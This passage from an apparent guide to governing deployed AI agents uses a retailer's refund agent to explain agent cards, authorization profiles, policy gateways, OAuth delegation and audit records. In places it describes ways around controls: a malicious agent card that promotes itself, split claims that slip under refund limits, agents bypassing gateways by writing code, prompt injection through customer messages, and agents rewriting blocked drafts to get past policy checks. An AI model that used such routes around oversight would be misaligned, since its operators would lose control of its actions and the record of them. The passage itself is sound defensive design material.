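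Still, the interviewees' problem is real, and a registry takes little effort. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about small and medium-sized companies, recommends one as part of a minimal set of controls, with a business owner and a technical owner for each agent. It also recommends a formal process for changing an agent's prompts, models, tools and retrieval sources. A retailer with one refund agent could manage with a spreadsheet, as long as each row points to the current description and someone is responsible for updating it.

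The company writes the governance card about itself, and outsiders rarely see it, which is a weakness the research index avoids. But the company can inspect its own agents and record the exact prompt and access settings, which Staufer and colleagues could not get from public documents.

Other variants are appearing in particular industries. *AGENT-O* (2026) defines an agent card as a structured report on a healthcare agent, with separate entries for a model's role, its specification and its deployment. This would let a hospital record that two agents use the same model for different jobs.

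### The card other agents read

Programmers mostly know the agent card as a file that one piece of software reads to find another. It belongs to Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could pass work to each other. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how it works. A company publishes the card at a standard location on its website. Another company's agent fetches the card, and that agent's model reads the descriptions to decide whether to send any work.

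*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 possible fields for the card, eight of them required. The required fields are the name, description, version, available connections, protocol features ("capabilities"), default input formats, default output formats, and skills. Each skill has a name and a free-text description, and may have sample requests. The optional fields include the organization behind the agent, the rules for logging in, and the digital signature.

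A card for the retailer's fraud-check agent might list a skill called "score refund claims" and the address to send claims to. It would not identify the model, tools, memory or plan behind the answers, because A2A deliberately treats the other agent as a closed box. Google Cloud's reference describes a skill as something the agent is "highly likely to succeed at", but the card has no field for test results or other evidence of that.

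A signature lets the retailer check that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. It doesn't establish whether the retailer should trust the key's owner, as Ghumare points out in the second part of the guide. Even an authentic card can contain false claims about what an agent does. An unsigned card still conforms to the protocol. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that A2A leaves the two organizations to define their own legal relationship.

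Few companies publish these cards openly. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two annotators read all of them and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. The annotators judged only the text, so a card they considered harmless could still describe an agent that does not work.

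A smaller survey, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), had more discouraging results. It found cards from 65 organizations, but software following the protocol could read only ten of them. The two surveys searched different sets of sites and may have applied different standards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used a lightweight check that the eight required fields were present, while many of the cards that API Evangelist rejected had a field in the wrong format. Neither survey would have found cards that companies use only on their internal networks.

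The fraud agent's card has enough information for the retailer to connect to the agent, but not enough to complete the "connected agents" entry in the retailer's own description. The retailer would have to ask the fraud company for the model version and test results, and for a promise to notify it when either changes.

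## Writing down what the agent may do

The refund agent's description lists a payment tool and the results of 500 simulated complaints, but a supervisor cannot tell from it whether the agent may pay a customer $180. The retailer has to decide that separately, and may have to do so for each department that uses the agent. If it also uses the agent for wholesale customers, whose typical order is $4,000, a $50 limit would send almost every complaint to a supervisor. The wholesale department would want different limits and approvers, even though the agent's abilities are the same.

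In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet (2026) describes an agent with plenty of ability and few written limits. The startup Andon Labs put the agent, Mona, in charge of a small café in Stockholm as an experiment in letting AI run a real business. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. Duet argues that human employees bring judgment and caution to a job, but an organization has to set an agent's limits for it. A spending limit would have made Mona's mistake cheaper, even though it would not have made Mona better at matching orders to a menu. Such a limit is worth having while an agent's competence is in doubt.

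### The World Economic Forum's profile

The World Economic Forum's template for an authorization record is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). Each profile covers one deployment in one workflow, so the retailer would need one for the online shop and another for the wholesale department. The developer provides the technical facts, often through an agent card. The organization that deploys the agent decides its role and limits, and fills in seven sections.

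| Section | Contents | Who leads | Complete when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Mission, excluded tasks, escalation triggers | Deployment owner | The organization has approved these and named the owner |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data, jurisdictions | Deployment owner, with IT | The owner accepts the documented workflow |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions | Deployment owner, with risk and compliance staff | Every consequential event has a checkpoint and an approver |
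| D. Controls and enforcement | The software that enforces each limit | Engineers | Every limit has an enforcement point that nobody can bypass in normal operation |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Risk tier, test results, evidence required for more authority | Deployment owner, with developers and subject experts | The agent meets the test thresholds for its risk tier |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Live monitoring, past failures, every material change | Operations staff | Monitoring works and staff have practiced escalation |
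| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Approvals, review dates, triggers for renewal | Governance or risk staff | The required people have signed and set the review dates |

The retailer would fill this in by stages. In the design phase, staff complete sections A to C, plan D and E, and decide whose approval G will need. The deployment owner and a risk owner must approve that draft before the work continues, a step the Forum calls a phase gate. Engineers specify the agent's tools and checkpoints before anyone sets its risk tier, because access to a payment tool, for example, makes an agent more dangerous.

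Engineers then build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment where it cannot do anything irreversible. The gate to live operation requires working controls, test results above the thresholds, active monitoring and signatures. If the refund agent kept paying out on the wrong orders in the sandbox, the retailer would have to go back and change something, perhaps lowering the limit for refunds without approval. The last gate applies for as long as the agent is live, and the organization satisfies it by reviewing the agent on time and re-approving it after material changes.

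The Forum based the profile on workshops, interviews and working-group meetings, and calls it an early contribution toward a standard. The Forum reports no pilot results, so there is no evidence yet that organizations with a completed profile have fewer incidents. Most completion tests check whether somebody has defined or approved something, so a retailer could pass them with a badly chosen limit.

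### Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions

Section C sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For example, the refund agent may pay refunds of up to $50, needs a supervisor for some others, and may not pay any above $500. The default is minimum privilege, which means the agent should start with only the permissions its job requires.

A consequential event is an output or action with significant legal, financial, security, safety or reputational effects. The organization keeps a register of these events that records why each one matters, whether it is reversible, which checkpoint it must pass, who approves it and how to escalate it. The register can include actions that look harmless in a list of tools. For example, sending email is a routine permission, but an email that promises a customer $700 belongs in the register.

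An escalation trigger is a condition that requires the agent to hand a case to a person, whatever the amount. The retailer might use as a trigger any complaint that mentions an injury, or any case in which the fraud-check agent fails to respond.

The more actions a cautious retailer makes conditional, the more requests its supervisors have to review. If one in ten of its 10,000 monthly refunds exceeds $50, supervisors receive about 33 requests a day. If it lowered the threshold to $20 and half of all refunds exceeded that, they would receive about 167. NIST's warning about consent fatigue applies here, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds that a reviewer with too much context to read and too little time may approve requests without properly checking them. Someone can also manipulate an agent into requesting approval through a series of steps that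 each look innocent.

They propose letting software decide when to ask, based on what the agent has already done in the run, and showing the reviewer the steps that matter. The World Economic Forum accepts automatic checks in place of human ones for some consequential events, which would leave supervisors free for the larger refunds. It also suggests rotating approvers, setting time limits for escalation and running calibration exercises on cases with known answers. Neither source has measured whether such remedies work, but the retailer could test its own supervisors by slipping in a few refund requests for orders it has already refunded in full and counting how many they approve.

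### Tying each limit to software

The quickest way to impose the $50 limit is to write it into the system prompt. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an instruction makes a breach less likely but cannot block a call that exceeds the limit. Ordinary access control can block calls, but it usually checks only which agent is calling which tool, not the amount. They propose a separate program that checks each action before it happens, using the details of the request and the history of the run.

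Companies can already buy something similar. Since March, Amazon's cloud business has offered a gateway that intercepts each of an agent's tool requests and checks it against written policies, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The policies are kept outside the agent's code, so compliance staff can change a limit without modifying the agent.

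Under section D of the World Economic Forum's profile, every limit in section C needs an enforcement point like this, and no critical limit may depend solely on another AI model to watch for breaches. The best place for the enforcement point depends on the limit. The retailer can set the $500 ceiling in the payment service, where it holds even if someone later connects the agent by another route. The approval rule has to run somewhere that can look up approvals, such as the gateway. A ban on promising money by email is harder to enforce because a promise has no amount field to check. One solution is to let the agent announce refunds only through a template that the payment service fills in after it has paid.

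The checking program can also fail, and the retailer must then either stop all refunds or let the agent pay them unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the only acceptable default wherever regulation requires such controls. They also concede that an agent able to write and run its own code might find a way around the gateway. The refund agent has no tool for running code, and the retailer should consider this risk carefully before giving it one.

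### Policy Cards

A gateway cannot enforce a paragraph of English. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes a file that both people and software can read, with ten sections covering scope, rules, obligations, monitoring and related matters. Each rule states who acts, what they do, to what, under which condition, and with what effect. The effect is "allow", "deny" or "require_escalation", which correspond closely to permitted, prohibited and conditional actions. The retailer's approval rule could look like this:

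```
{
  "id": "AR-REFUND-APPROVAL",
  "subject": "refund_agent",
  "action": "issue_refund",
  "resource": "order",
  "condition": "amount > 50 AND amount <= 500",
  "effect": "require_escalation",
  "evidence_required": ["order_id", "amount", "approver_id"]
}
```

The last line lists the evidence the system must save whenever the rule applies. Obligations must always happen under stated conditions, such as telling a customer about fees or recording consent. A validator program rejects a card that lacks a section, expires before it starts or relies on evidence that nobody logs.

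The validator checks the form of the rules, but rules that pass can still leave some cases uncovered. Mavračić prints three rules from a card for a bank's payments agent. One allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to established payees, another escalates suspicious payments, and the last denies payments to sanctioned parties and in similar cases. None of them covers a low-risk payment of 5,000 to an established payee. The full card may have a rule for it, since these three are only a selection, but if it doesn't, the validator's published checks would not reveal the gap. A card therefore needs a default, and the safe default is to refuse anything that no rule allows.

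The bank's card also sets a target that at most 1% of payment attempts breach policy over 30 days. For the retailer, that would allow up to 100 forbidden refunds a month. Mavračić separately lists critical events, such as a transfer without an identity check, that trigger an immediate review even if they happen only once. Any breach of the $500 ceiling belongs on that list.

Mavračić expects gateways to enforce the cards but also suggests that agents could read their own cards and check themselves. Self-checking has the same weakness as a system prompt, because an agent that misreads or ignores its card can still act.

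The cards have had little testing. Mavračić wrote example cards for banking, clinical triage and military planning, which pass the validator. He also describes how to stress-test an agent with simulated fraud, but reports no measurements from running agents. *The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a planning template for agent projects, includes an optional link to a Policy Card. This shows interest from another researcher but does not test the idea.

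Some evidence suggests that enforced limits work once somebody has written them. *APEX* (2026) reports a small experiment with agents that pay for online services, in which budget rules cut total spending from $550 to $400. The system also blocked all 20 attempts to reuse an old payment. The checks raised the average time per request from 8 to 87 milliseconds, which a customer waiting for a refund would not notice.

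### Turning prose into rules

Most companies already have their rules in prose, written for human staff who can ask what a sentence means. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example of a rule that blocks a bank transfer if the total "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The wording leaves unclear whether a failed transfer counts. AWS's conversion tool counts it, which is the stricter reading.

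AWS advises authors to state whether they mean attempts or completed actions, over what period, for which customer or account, and exactly where the threshold falls. The threshold is easy to get wrong. A sample policy in AWS's documentation allows refunds of "less than $500", while the retailer allows refunds of up to $500, so the policy leaves out a refund of exactly $500. The conversion tool can check that a rule is well formed, but a person still has to check that it matches what the author intended.

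Other rules cannot be translated at all. AWS's example is a requirement that agents always act in the customer's best financial interest, which specifies no action for the gateway to refuse. AWS would put this requirement in the agent's instructions, tests and training. A rule to black out Social Security numbers also cannot be translated, because AWS's gateway can refuse a request but cannot edit it.

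Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that policy engines built to answer "allow" or "deny" handle duties badly. A company might let an agent install software on condition that it then notifies the head of security by a set deadline. Their prototype attaches that duty to the permission and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. It can also represent waivers, state which of two conflicting rules takes precedence, and apply a rule about health records to every kind of health record without listing them. It reaches a decision in under 10 milliseconds, although it only simulates checking credentials.

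*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) offers another reply, combining fixed rules with a language model's judgment of context. A fixed rule escalates every payment above a threshold, while a model helps judge whether a computer command is destructive. The combination covers more cases than fixed rules alone, but the model may judge the same case differently next time. Kaptein and colleagues want the rules to be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. The retailer could reasonably use fixed rules for money and leave the tone of an email to a model.

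### The refund agent's authorization record

Here is version 7 of the retailer's record for its online shop, with invented details:

| ACAP section | Entry | Where software enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Scope | Complaints about delivered shop orders; no wholesale orders. Owner: head of customer service | Gateway rejects wholesale order numbers |
| A. Escalation | A person takes over if a customer reports an injury or the fraud check gives no answer | Harness pauses the run |
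| B. Context | US customers; names, addresses and order histories | Database shows the agent shop orders only |
| C. Permitted | Read orders, email customers, refund up to $50 | Gateway |
| C. Conditional | Refund over $50 and up to $500 after a named supervisor approves that order and amount; each approval works once and lapses after 30 minutes | Gateway looks up the approval |
| C. Prohibited | Refund over $500; pay a card other than the one the customer used; promise an unpaid refund | Payment service for the first two; email template for the third |
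| D. Stopping | Duty manager can switch off the payment tool or the whole agent | Gateway |
| E. Evidence | Required: ledger right in 95% of tests, no refund over $500. Result for release 3.2: 96.2%, none | Release system blocks untested versions |
| F. Monitoring | Staff compare refund emails with the ledger every evening | Payment service exports the ledger |
| G. Validity | Signed 30 October 2026 by the owner and the finance director; expires 30 April 2027 | Gateway reads the expiry date |

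The wording of the conditional entry determines what an approval allows. In a sample rule from AWS, a supervisor's approval covers a particular charge for 30 minutes but does not specify an amount or a number of uses. Unless another rule prevented it, an agent could get approval while planning a $510 refund and then refund $900 on the same charge.

Version 7 still has a loophole. If a customer orders two $40 lamps together and reports one broken on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the agent refunds $40 each time without asking anyone. If the customer reported both at once, the $80 refund would go to a supervisor. This customer may be honest, but anyone who learns of the limit can split a claim to stay under it. Eleven $50 refunds on one large order would total $550, more than even a supervisor may approve.

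Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Compositional Policy Violations*. Their example is a purchasing agent with a limit of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90, which each pass the check on single purchases but total $270. More accurate checks on single purchases would not help, because no single purchase breaks the daily limit. Unlike the company in their example, the retailer has not written down such a limit, so an auditor who compared the lamp refunds with version 7 would find no breach. The record would also pass the World Economic Forum's test for section D, because every limit in it has an enforcement point.

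The repair is to apply the existing thresholds to the total for the order. Let *P* be the refunds already paid or in progress on an order, *a* the new request, and *T* = *P* + *a*. Version 8 would say:

- If *T* ≤ $50, the agent may pay.
- If $50 < *T* ≤ $500, a supervisor must approve.
- If *T* > $500, the agent may not pay.

For the first lamp, *T* is $40 and the agent pays. For the second, *T* is $40 + $40 = $80 and the request goes to a supervisor.

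The definition of *P* includes payments in progress because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both be checked against a total of zero. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, counts pending amounts toward its daily, weekly and monthly limits. *P* excludes failed payments because a $40 refund that failed once and then succeeded would otherwise count as $80 and waste a supervisor's time.

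The total also has to carry over from one conversation to the next. AWS's gateway can add up earlier payments, but only within a session, which is a group of requests that share an identifier. If each conversation is its own session, a check on Tuesday will not include a refund made on Monday. The payment service keeps a ledger of every refund on the order, so version 8 should take *P* from that ledger.

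The new rule must replace the old one, because systems combine rules in different ways. *AESP* approves a payment if any one policy permits it, so the old $50 permission would still allow the second lamp refund, regardless of the new policy. In AWS's Dogwood language, a prohibition overrides a permission, so adding a prohibition would block the refund.

A customer can still split claims across several orders. The retailer could also limit each customer's monthly total, but someone with three accounts would get around it. As Kurady and colleagues note, a complete record of payments does not help if the software adds up the wrong group.

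### Expiry and renewal

An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduce an agent as a cautious pilot, then gradually relax its confirmation steps and raise its thresholds. An account they quote attributes the result to the absence of any decision rather than to a bad one.

To prevent this, section G of the World Economic Forum's profile requires the organization to authorize the agent again if its scope, context, tools, authority or risk tier changes, or after incidents or a drift in its behavior. An increase in authority also has to pass the promotion gates in section E. To raise the solo limit from $50 to $100, the retailer would need new test results, a stable record in live use and new signatures.

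Changes to the agent itself are harder to classify. Teams must assess each one, whether a new model or an edited prompt, and renew the authorization if it affects what the agent can do in practice. The retailer could simplify this by requiring renewal for every new model and letting the owner decide whether smaller edits need it.

The profile requires a schedule of reviews but no expiry date, so an agent could keep working even if everyone forgot to review it. Mavračić's format has an optional field for an end date. The requirements for exceptions to a rule are stricter, because each exception must have an approver, a justification and a fixed duration. In the clinical example, a remote clinic can override a triage rule for 12 hours if two people approve.

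An expiry date only helps if software acts on it. The retailer could set the gateway to send every refund to a supervisor from 1 May 2027 until somebody renews the record. Customers would still get their money, and the extra work would remind staff to renew it. If the retailer retires the agent instead, it has to remove the agent's access to the payment tool and assign the agent's open complaints to somebody else.

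## Recording who delegated the authority

The retailer wrote its authorization record for its own use, and a payment service cannot rely on the refund agent's description of it. Before moving any money, the service needs a grant, which is a permission that an access-control system issues with a scope and a period of validity.

The service uses authentication to confirm that the caller is the refund agent, and authorization to confirm that the refund agent may do what it requests. If the agent requests a $600 payout, it passes authentication but fails authorization.

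### From a written rule to a token

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for issuing grants. *AAuth* (2026), Dick Hardt's proposal for a newer protocol, describes how people used to give their passwords to outside web applications so the applications could fetch data from other sites. OAuth lets people approve limited access instead.

Suppose Maria, who works in customer service, wants the refund agent to handle a complaint for her. The agent's software sends her browser to the retailer's authorization server, the system that issues grants. Maria logs in on that server, so the agent never sees her password, and approves the access the agent requested. The server sends the agent a one-time code. The agent proves its own identity to the server and trades the code for an access token, a string it attaches to each later request. The payment service checks the token before it pays.

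A token's scope is usually a short label such as "refunds:create", which doesn't include a $50 limit or a running total for the order. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request more specific permissions, such as a payment of a stated amount, but the payment service or the gateway still has to apply the retailer's other rules. The same label could appear on tokens issued under versions 7 and 8 of the authorization record, so the retailer should save the version number with every grant.

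The refund agent does most of its work without an employee, such as answering a customer's complaint overnight. For this work, OAuth lets the agent get a token in its own name, but that token doesn't identify a person. The retailer is still the principal, but an investigator can learn which manager allowed the payment only from the authorization record.

### Borrowed logins

Many people skip this record and give the agent their own login. A payment the agent makes then looks the same in the log as one they made themselves.

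| How the agent logs in | What the payment log shows | What an investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| With Maria's password | Maria paid $38 | Whether Maria or the agent made the payment |
| As itself, for no particular employee | The refund agent paid $38 | Who put the agent to work, and under which rules |
| As itself, on Maria's behalf | The refund agent paid $38 for Maria | Whether Maria wanted this payment |

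NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It considers this especially important in finance and health care, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction afterwards.

A coding agent on an engineer's laptop often uses the engineer's access to the company's cloud account, so their actions can be hard to tell apart. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to distinguish them in AWS's activity log. Claude Code, Codex and similar agents leave a session number in the settings of any program they start. Steele has the company's login system add this number to the token it issues, along with whether a person or an agent is acting, and AWS copies both into its log. If a storage folder disappears, an investigator can then find the session that deleted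 it. The method depends on agents leaving the session number in place. Steele thinks they generally do, but a missing number does not prove that a person acted.

### Three linked tokens

In 2025, South and colleagues proposed at ICML, a machine-learning conference, separate tokens for the user, the agent and the permission that connects them. The user's token comes from OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth that many websites already use. The agent's token identifies the agent and can include details such as its capabilities and known limits. The delegation token states what the agent may do for the user and for how long. It refers to the other two tokens and has a digital signature that reveals any later change.

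If Maria delegated a complaint this way, the payment service could check that the delegation token refers to her and to the refund agent calling it. Another agent that copied the token would also have to impersonate the refund agent to use it. An auditor could later follow the references from the payment to the permission, and then to Maria.

The agent's token is the most useful addition for documentation because it could link to the agent description. An ordinary OAuth token identifies the agent but need not contain anything about its release or test results.

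South and colleagues also want software to turn a user's plain-language permission into access rules. This has the same problem as the retailer's attempts to turn its policies into code. A permission such as "handle my small complaints" doesn't define "small". The paper proposes a design but does not report a trial in a working business, so it leaves open how often people would approve rules that grant more access than they intended.

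### The IETF's draft

The IETF is working on a less ambitious approach that mostly combines existing standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues published the latest version of their draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), on 6 July. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on identity for software workloads, then adopted it, and by 9 September had replaced it with the group's own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the new document's name as "AI Identity Management System", or AIMS. The new document is still a draft, and the group may have changed the July wording.

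The July text treats an agent as a workload, an ordinary running program that uses a language model. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials that prove the identifier belongs to it. Kasselman and colleagues advise against static API keys, the long-lived passwords that many programs use, because anyone who copies a key can use it and the key does not show who is calling. The agent's credentials must never reach the language model, since a hostile message could cause it to reveal them.

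When an agent acts for somebody, its access token has one field for the agent (`client_id`) and another for the user or system it acts for (`sub`). The services that receive the token must use both to decide whether to allow the request. For Maria's complaint, the payment service could check that the refund agent may issue refunds and that Maria may request them. These checks would stop a junior employee who isn't allowed to issue refunds from getting around the rule by asking the agent.

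The draft does not cover how to turn a task into a list of permissions. It leaves this to a planning step that happens before the agent requests access. An auditor would therefore find a valid token for each payment but could not tell why the agent needed that much access unless the retailer had recorded the reason.

### Why a click is not enough

If a $180 refund needs a supervisor's approval, the agent's chat window might display "Refund $180 on order 7731?" above an "approve" button. The harness draws that window, receives the click and reports it to the payment service, which has no independent evidence that anyone clicked. A bug could make the harness display $180 but request $810. An attacker who controlled the harness could report clicks that never happened. If the supervisor went to lunch and left the screen unlocked, someone else could click the button.

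Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not authorization by itself. The agent has to turn it into a grant from the authorization server before acting on the approval. The server can, for example, send a notification to the supervisor's phone, where she approves or refuses without the agent ever handling her credentials. The server could then issue a grant for $180 on order 7731 that works once and lapses after 30 minutes, as version 7 of the retailer's record requires. If the harness asks for $810, the payment service can detect that the grant does not cover it.

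The retailer should keep the exact text that appeared on her phone along with the grant. The design still has a technical gap, because the notification protocol that Kasselman and colleagues suggest is built for approvals that the agent starts. It fits badly when the need for approval appears partway through a run, for example when a payment service checks the order total and requires a person to confirm it. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, lists mid-run approval among the remaining gaps, although it generally attributes the problems with agent identity to an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards.

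### NIST's questions

The concept paper that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published in February includes several questions about delegation. It asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle agents that act "on behalf of" someone, and how to connect an agent's identity with a person's when that person must approve a step. It also asks how to trace an action back to a human authorization that nobody can later deny.

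NIST planned to start with agents inside companies, where the owner can see and control most of the system, and to leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The refund agent would be covered in the first stage, but a customer's personal shopping agent asking for a refund would not.

Comments closed on 2 April. According to NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. NIST now publishes material and takes feedback on a rolling basis. It also plans to produce a practice guide with a worked example from its laboratory. The guide would be more useful to the retailer than another list of questions, but it does not seem to have appeared yet.

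### A hand-over to the fraud agent

A customer claims $180 for a broken mirror, and the refund agent asks the outside company's fraud agent to check the claim. The fraud agent needs permission to read the order and to ask the customer for a photograph. Suppose version 9 of the retailer's authorization record lets the refund agent pass on both permissions.

The refund agent should ask the retailer's authorization server for a second, narrower grant that only the fraud agent can use. Sending its own token with its request to the fraud agent would be easiest, but the fraud agent could then read every shop order and pay refunds of up to $50, and the retailer's log would attribute everything it did to the refund agent. Kasselman and colleagues warn tools against forwarding tokens in this way.

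| What to record | Refund agent's grant | Fraud agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | G-100 | G-101, derived from G-100 |
| Principal | Retailer | Retailer |
| Who may use it | Refund agent, release 3.2 | Fraud agent, and the company that runs it |
| Source of the authority | Head of customer service, record version 9 | Refund agent, under the hand-over rule in version 9 |
| Purpose | Handle shop complaints | Check the claim on order 7731 |
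| Scope | Read shop orders, email customers, refund up to $50 | Read order 7731, send its customer one email asking for a photograph |
| Further hand-over | To the fraud agent, for reading and email only | None |
| Valid on 4 December | 14:00 to 15:00 | 14:05 to 14:15 |
| Ends early if | The duty manager stops the agent | G-100 ends, or the complaint closes |

The server should reject the second grant unless it stays within the limits of the first. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sets of actions that the two grants allow, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are their expiry times, the server has to check that *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ and *t*₂ ≤ *t*₁. Here the fraud agent can access one order out of thousands, send one email to one customer, and make no payments. Its grant expires 45 minutes before the refund agent's.

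The retailer also has to remain visible as the principal. OAuth's Token Exchange standard, which covers trading one token for another, lets the new token keep the retailer in the `sub` field and put the fraud agent in the `act` field, with the refund agent nested inside as the previous actor. The standard requires services to ignore previous actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so the nested entry is useful only to someone who reads the record later.

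### Where the hand-over can fail

*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* lists five ways delegated authority can fail even when no system has broken down: the authority may not be properly bounded, attested, enforced, authenticated or interpreted. The paper, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, is an editor's draft at the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group that develops identity standards.

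The bounds on G-101 look sound, since an agent may pass on only authority that it holds. Limits on money need more care because they can add up across helpers. If the refund agent gave two helpers permission to refund up to $50 each, together they could pay $100 on one order, even though neither would have more authority than the refund agent. The order total in version 8 prevents this because the payment service adds up refunds regardless of who requests them. The ban on further hand-overs could also backfire. Bucci and colleagues point out that people who cannot delegate part of a job tend to share their credentials instead. If the fraud company uses a separate agent to examine photographs, the retailer would do better to allow a third grant that covers only the photograph.

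Attestation means keeping verifiable evidence that connects a permission to what somebody did with it. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed the permission and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid permission, and the designers fixed this by using one signature for both. The fraud agent should likewise sign its email request together with the grant's identifier, G-101, so that nobody can present the grant as permission for a different email.

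The expiry time matters for enforcement. If the duty manager stops the refund agent at 14:08, an email tool that checks only the signature and expiry time on the fraud agent's token will accept requests until 14:15. A tool that checks G-101 with the authorization server before each action can refuse them from 14:08 on. An email already being sent when the manager stops the agent may still go out, and no design can entirely prevent this. If the server doesn't respond, Bucci and colleagues say the tool should refuse, except in cases such as emergency access, where refusing could do more harm.

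The customer might instead withdraw the complaint at 14:07. Nobody has revoked anything, and the token is still valid, but the agent no longer has a reason to ask for a photograph. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". The grant's last entry is meant to prevent it, but that works only if closing a complaint in the retailer's software cancels the grants attached to it. A renewed token has the same problem, because renewal shows only that the agent's credentials still work, not that anyone still wants the job done.

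Good authentication would keep a stranger from posing as the fraud agent, unless the stranger had stolen its key. It would not keep the real fraud agent from following instructions hidden in the customer's message. Whether the key is stolen or the agent follows hidden instructions, the narrow scope limits the damage to one order and one email.

None of these controls would catch a misunderstanding. The refund agent might write "check this claim carefully", and the fraud agent might email the customer to demand a police report along with the photograph. The grant allows one email to this customer, so the email tool would send it. A template for photograph requests would prevent this mistake, but other instructions would still lose detail each time one agent rephrased them for another. The retailer should keep the wording of each hand-over as well as the permissions, so that an investigator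 can see where the meaning changed.

Bucci and colleagues describe a case in which a person and an AI agent wrote an IETF draft about gaps in delegated authority and submitted it through an open GitHub page. The submission system recognized a valid contributor, but the working group had not authorized the draft.

### Between organizations

The hand-over was fairly easy because the retailer controlled the order database, the email tool and the server that issued both grants. It becomes harder if the fraud agent has to look up the customer in a card company's database, because the card company's server has no record of G-101 and no basis for accepting it.

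Kasselman and colleagues recommend a method that chains grants across organizations. The agent exchanges its current token for a signed statement at its own organization's server, then presents that statement to the card company's server, which issues its own token. This works if the card company has already agreed to trust the server that signed the statement. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton and colleagues, 2026) would reduce the set-up work by letting a company trust an agent platform once instead of registering every agent on it. But that draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, so it doesn't address cases where the card company needs to know who the agent is acting for.

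*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing tokens suit a single organization and a small number of hand-overs, and do not adequately limit or verify authority that agents keep passing on. Bucci and colleagues favor two newer formats that limit authority better, ZCAP and UCAN, in which a holder can narrow a permission before passing it on but can never widen it. Neither format tracks whether the original job is over. Hardt's AAuth records the agent's mission, but according to Bucci and colleagues it does not yet support permissions that narrow at each step. Flanagan notes that an unrelated proposal is also called AAuth. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to combine evidence of the user's consent with longer chains of delegation in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted.

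Even with a perfect token format, the companies would still have to agree on what the permissions mean. The retailer may use "order history" to mean the past year's purchases, while the fraud company uses it to mean everything the customer has ever bought. The retailer can revoke G-101 to block further reading, but this doesn't retrieve what the fraud company has already copied. To retrieve that data, the retailer needs a contract and a record of what the fraud agent read before the grant ended.

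Bucci and colleagues raise another problem, which mostly concerns individuals. Suppose someone authorizes an agent to manage their bills and then has a stroke. Every token remains valid, but the person can no longer change or cancel the instructions. Bucci and colleagues want systems to check whether the principal can still take part, using five states from normal to permanently incapacitated, and to transfer control to a representative when necessary. No current standard provides a signal for this. Software would have to infer the person's state by monitoring their behavior closely, and a wrong guess could lock a healthy person out of their own affairs. Bucci and colleagues accept that who should have the power to make that judgment is an open legal question.

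## Recording what the agent did

The authorization server's records can show that a supervisor allowed the refund agent to pay $180 for the broken mirror on order 7731, but not whether the agent paid it, paid it twice, or tried to pay $810 first. Zhao similarly writes that a configuration shows an auditor what an agent could have done, and only the run record shows what it did.

### Which events to record

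A run produces far more data than anyone will want to read. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) limits the record to actions that a policy might cover: tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and hand-overs. For the refund agent, that includes every order lookup and every message to the fraud agent, but not the model's internal calculations.

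Programmers usually remember to log successful calls, but failed calls are easier to forget and can change what a success means. Nian and colleagues give the example of a company's agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log records both steps but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second version. Without those events, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get around the policy. Similarly, if the refund agent asks to pay $600, is refused, and then asks to pay $500, the auditor needs to see the first request.

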